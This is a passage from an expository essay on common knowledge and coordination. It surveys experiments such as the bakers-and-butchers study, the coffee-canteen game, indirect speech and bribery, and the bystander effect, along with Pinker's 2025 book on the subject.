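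Now suppose that Ann is friends with Carol instead of Dan. There are still four friendships, but Ann, Bob and Carol are all friends with one another. It is common knowledge among these three that all of them are willing, so they can revolt together. Dan knows only about Carol and himself, so he stays at home. More people revolt than before, even though fewer know that there are enough rebels.

The three friends' common knowledge makes a revolt possible but doesn't guarantee one. Staying at home remains an equilibrium, since none of them would revolt alone. The model also assumes that people revolt only if they are certain of success. If Ann were content with a good chance of success, she might revolt in the square as well.

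### Bakers and butchers

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, gave people a choice between a guaranteed profit from working alone and a larger one from working with a partner. They ran four experiments with 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

In the version that the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes, participants imagined that they were bakers. They could make dinner rolls for a small profit, or hot-dog buns for a larger one, but the buns paid off only if the butcher made hot dogs. The butcher would do so only if the day's price was high enough. Participants learned the price in one of four ways:

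| How the news arrived | What the baker knew about the butcher | Bakers who made buns |
|---|---|---|
| A messenger told only the baker | Nothing | About 10% |
| The messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know the baker had heard | He knew the price | Just under half |
| The messenger also told the butcher that the baker would hear | He knew the price, and knew that the baker would know it | Just under half |
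| A loudspeaker told everyone | He had heard the same public announcement | About 90% |

Thomas's own round figures, in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), are about 15%, 50% and 85%.

A baker who reasoned perfectly, and expected the butcher to do the same, would make rolls in the first three cases. In the second, the butcher thinks the baker hasn't heard the price, so he expects rolls and makes no hot dogs. In the third, the butcher knows the baker has heard the price but thinks the baker doesn't know that the butcher has heard it too, so he again expects rolls and makes no hot dogs. About half the participants made buns anyway. The loudspeaker made a large difference to their choices, but the extra level of knowledge in the third case had little effect.

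Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category. The results support this, because people who gained confidence with every level should have made buns more often in the third case than in the second, and they did not. The size of the payoffs also had no clear effect, which would be surprising if participants were weighing risks against gains.

### A loud signal or a public one?

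A loudspeaker is also more noticeable than a messenger, and perhaps more convincing. De Freitas and colleagues point out that a public signal might make people coordinate without thinking about what others know or think. Corals coordinate this way when they release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon.

Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker ran another experiment that deals with this problem better. They asked people to sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" to a panel of judges, whom the singers could see on a screen. Some singers believed the judges knew they were visible, and others believed they didn't. All the singers actually saw a recording. The singers were embarrassed in both conditions, but much more so when they thought everyone knew who could see whom. The song, the judges and the screen were the same in both conditions, so a louder or clearer signal cannot explain the difference.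 A two-way link might still feel more like meeting the judges in person, which could be embarrassing in itself.

Other research suggests that publicity works by making people more confident about what others will do. Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, reports online experiments with groups of six. Each person had 30 cents to keep or put into a common pot. If enough people contributed, the experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally among all six. Otherwise the contributors lost their money. When all six had to contribute, for example, success gave each of them 60 cents.

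People contributed more often when the required number was common knowledge than when they alone knew it for certain. They also predicted more contributions from others and were surer of those predictions, and these two differences statistically accounted for part of the effect. In a separate study, Deutchman found that children use common knowledge to coordinate by age six, and that it works for them in the same way. The adult experiments compared common knowledge only with private knowledge, so they cannot show whether one or two levels beyond private knowledge would work as well.

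### When private messages worked better

In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) found a case where a public announcement came second. Ninety students in Rome played thirteen rounds in pairs, with new partners each time. In each round, both players picked a number from 1 to 7. A player earned 6 points plus the lower of the two numbers, minus the amount by which her own number exceeded it. If both picked 7, each got 13 points. A player who picked 7 while her partner picked 1 got 1 point, whereas picking 1 guaranteed 7 points.

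After three rounds, some students received advice to pick 7. One group saw it privately on their screens before every round. Another group saw it too, sent it to their partners, and received confirmation that the partners had read it. For a third group, the experimenter read it aloud once. The figures below cover the remaining ten rounds:

| How students received the advice | Pairs in which both picked 7 |
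|---|---|
| No advice | 13.8% |
| Privately on screen | 27.3% |
| By message, with confirmation | 52% |
| Read aloud | 28.8% |

The private groups saw the advice ten times, while the public group heard it only once. In the first round after the advice, before repetition could matter, about 80% of the 26 people in the message group picked 7, compared with about 60% of the 18 in the public group. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size in such small groups. The larger gap over ten rounds is harder to attribute to chance, although the statistical tests treated repeated choices by the same students as independent.

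The students' beliefs may explain the result. Those who saw the advice privately seem to have guessed that everyone else saw it too, so the experimenters had less control over the levels of knowledge than they intended. Clicking "send" and receiving a reply may also have felt like making an agreement with the partner. The public announcement gave the same advice but no sign that a particular partner would follow it.

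Devetag and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri and others, in which large groups played a similar game with advice from earlier players. Even when it was common knowledge that everyone could read all the advice, the groups ended up in the worst equilibrium. They reached the best one only when someone read the advice aloud. The advice was formally common knowledge in both cases, but players with a written sheet could wonder whether the others had read theirs. In these games, people's choices seem to depend on how confident they are that others have taken in the message, and not just on whether it is formally common knowledge.

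### Bribes, hints and plausible deniability

People sometimes try to keep a fact from becoming public. *Logic of indirect speech* (2008), by Pinker, Nowak and Lee, explains this with the example of a driver stopped for speeding who doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt or honest. Suppose a ticket costs $100, a bribe $50, and an arrest for bribery the equivalent of $1,000.

| What the driver does | Corrupt officer | Honest officer |
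|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $100 | $100 |
| Offers a bribe openly | $50 | $1,000 |
| Hints at a bribe | $50 | $100 |

An open bribe beats silence only if the driver is about 95% sure that the officer is corrupt. A hint is never worse than silence, as long as a corrupt officer understands it and an honest one cannot prove what it meant.

This example doesn't need common knowledge, because the driver fears what the officer can prove in court. Ordinary life has no such standard of proof, so Lee and Pinker extend the idea to requests that could damage a relationship in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*. In one of their stories, Michael drives his colleague Lisa home after dinner. Depending on the version, he remarks that it is only 10:30, invites her up to see his holiday pictures or the view from his balcony, or asks her outright to come up for sex. Participants rated what Lisa thought he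 meant, what Michael thought she thought, and so on.

Participants became less certain with each level after a hint, but stayed certain at every level after the open proposition. This fits the idea that a hint lets both people go on as if nothing had happened, even when both are fairly sure what it meant.

However, ordinary doubt would produce the same pattern. Suppose Lisa is 90% sure of what Michael meant, and each further judgement is 90% reliable. Confidence then falls to 81% at the next level and 73% at the one after. A message that leaves no doubt at the first level need not leave any at later levels. The experiment shows the effect of hints, but it separates the effects of publicity and clarity less well than the singing experiment does.

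### How many steps do players take?

Economists have measured levels of reasoning more directly, using games in which each further step changes the best choice. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) used a ring of players in which each player's payoff depended on her own action and her neighbour's. The first player had an action that was best whatever anyone else did. The second could work out what to do by assuming that the first was rational. The third had to assume that the second would work this out, and so on around the ring.

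Each subject made choices in eight games, taking different positions in two versions of the ring. The versions differed only in the payoffs of the player with the obvious choice. A subject several places away who changed her action to match must therefore have followed the reasoning that far. Kneeland classified the subjects as follows:

| What the subject's choices required | Share of subjects |
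|---|---|
| Being rational | 93% |
| Also believing that others are rational | 71% |
| Also believing that others believe this | 44% |
| At least one level more | 22% |

These numbers resemble the two or three steps that Bayer and Renou found in the dirty faces game. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that such numbers may depend on the choice of game. They also don't necessarily show how far people *can* reason. According to *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, at least 60% of subjects departed from common belief in rationality for some reason other than limited ability. For example, a player who can take four steps needs only two if she expects her neighbour to stop at one.

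### Coffee before nine o'clock

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, looked for the opposite mistake, treating a few levels of shared knowledge as common knowledge. Their 802 participants were paired as colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, the best outcome is to meet for coffee in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office, and both lose a lot of money if they go to different places.

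Someone who arrives at 8:50 has a problem, because her colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague with that problem, someone who arrives at 8:30 may have a colleague who worries about this, and so on. The only plan that removes all risk of a mismatch is for both always to go to the office, because if they ever go for coffee, there must be two neighbouring arrival times at which one goes to the canteen and the other doesn't.

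Hardly anyone saw this. Participants went to the canteen about half the time when they arrived at 8:50 and about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40. The 680 who played online for money started with a $10 bonus and kept $2.36 on average, when they could have kept $9.80 by always going to the office. Afterwards, fewer than 4% of participants said that no arrival time would be safe even with an agreement beforehand. 89% said that, for someone who arrives at 8:10, it is common knowledge that both colleagues came before 9:00, even though a chain of five steps leads from 8:10 to 9:00.

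Some of the 89% surely understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, as Bolander and colleagues acknowledge. Going for coffee at 8:10 was also reasonable, because other people did the same. But at the boundary, nearly half of the pairs with someone arriving at 8:50 failed to coordinate. Players did not learn to avoid these failures. Online players who had failed to coordinate went to the canteen a little less often afterwards, which only moved some of the later failures to earlier arrival times.

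### Do people climb the levels or see that something is public?

Pinker's view, as he puts it in the Next Big Idea Club's *From Game Theory to Gossip*, is that people don't think through a chain of "she knows that I know". They have a simple intuition that something is out in the open. The 2026 experiments by De Freitas and colleagues support this. In the first study, 60 participants rated how certain they were that a character in a story had various thoughts. When two characters had witnessed an event together, the average ratings were as follows:

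| Thought | Certainty |
|---|---|
| About the event itself | 87.7% |
| With two levels of knowledge | 76.2% |
| With four levels | 74.1% |
| With six levels | 72.5% |

If people worked through each level, they should have found six levels much harder than two, but the ratings hardly fell after the second. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards in a library where a student spills coffee. When the guards saw the spill and each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that a thought with 18 levels was justified. When each guard watched from behind a bookshelf, 17.5% of participants agreed.

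Participants also made mistakes in the other direction, giving ratings of 30% to 36% to thoughts about the other guard's knowledge even when neither guard could see the other. While designing the study, De Freitas and Pinker also credited characters with a level of knowledge they didn't have, and Huang noticed the error.

But people do sometimes climb a few levels, especially when they would like somebody else to do the work. An article in Behavioral Scientist explains the bystander effect, that people are less likely to help when others could help too, as a game in which one volunteer is enough and nobody wants to be the one. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2016), in *Recursive Mentalizing and Common Knowledge in the Bystander Effect*, varied what members of a group knew about each other's knowledge that someone needed help. Suppose John and Michael are the only two who could help:

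- If John thinks that only he knows, he should help.
- If he knows that Michael knows, but Michael thinks John doesn't, he can leave it to Michael.
- If he knows that Michael knows that he knows, but Michael thinks John believes himself to be the only one, then Michael will leave it to John. John should help after all.

Participants' willingness to help rose and fell with the levels in this way, and the usual bystander effect appeared when the need was common knowledge. If people relied only on a sense of how public the need was, their willingness would not alternate like this. The bakers' choices, however, hardly differed between the second and third cases. People therefore seem to use both methods, counting a few levels when each one changes what they should do and otherwise looking for signs that everyone is watching.

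*Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, a 2019 review whose authors include De Freitas, Thomas and Pinker, covers these studies of markets, hints and bystanders and others on charity, embarrassment and moral condemnation. It concludes that people are highly sensitive to the difference between common knowledge and private or shared knowledge. The canteen game qualifies this conclusion by showing that people also take things to be public that are not.

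### From the emperor's clothes to the stock market

Pinker's *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025) makes the broadest claims for common knowledge, using it to explain political power, financial bubbles, laughter and tears. Pinker argues that dictators fear public criticism because, as Social Science Bites quotes him, "no regime has the firepower to intimidate every last citizen". Dictators depend on citizens who cannot count on each other, like the four people in Chwe's square. Pinker also asks why people keep so much private if common knowledge is so useful. He answers that many relationships could not survive complete honesty, as the Washington Examiner's *Steven Pinker on the games people play* reports.

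*The problem with common knowledge*, a review of the book in The Times, asks how common knowledge can emerge if everyone is lying about what they think. Part of the answer is that people can have common knowledge of what everyone *says*. When a crowd praises the emperor's clothes, each person's opinion stays private, and each may even take the public praise as evidence that the others can see the clothes. Publicity can therefore support a false belief as well as a true one. The experiments with bakers provide little evidence about this because nobody in them had a reason to doubt the announcement.

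The evidence for Pinker's examples is also uneven. An experimenter can change who knows that the judges are visible while keeping the rest of the performance the same, but nobody can rerun a stock-market crash with the same news delivered privately. A trader who sees prices fall learns something about what other traders know, but she also learns that the shares may be worth less and that her losses are growing. Any of these could make her sell.
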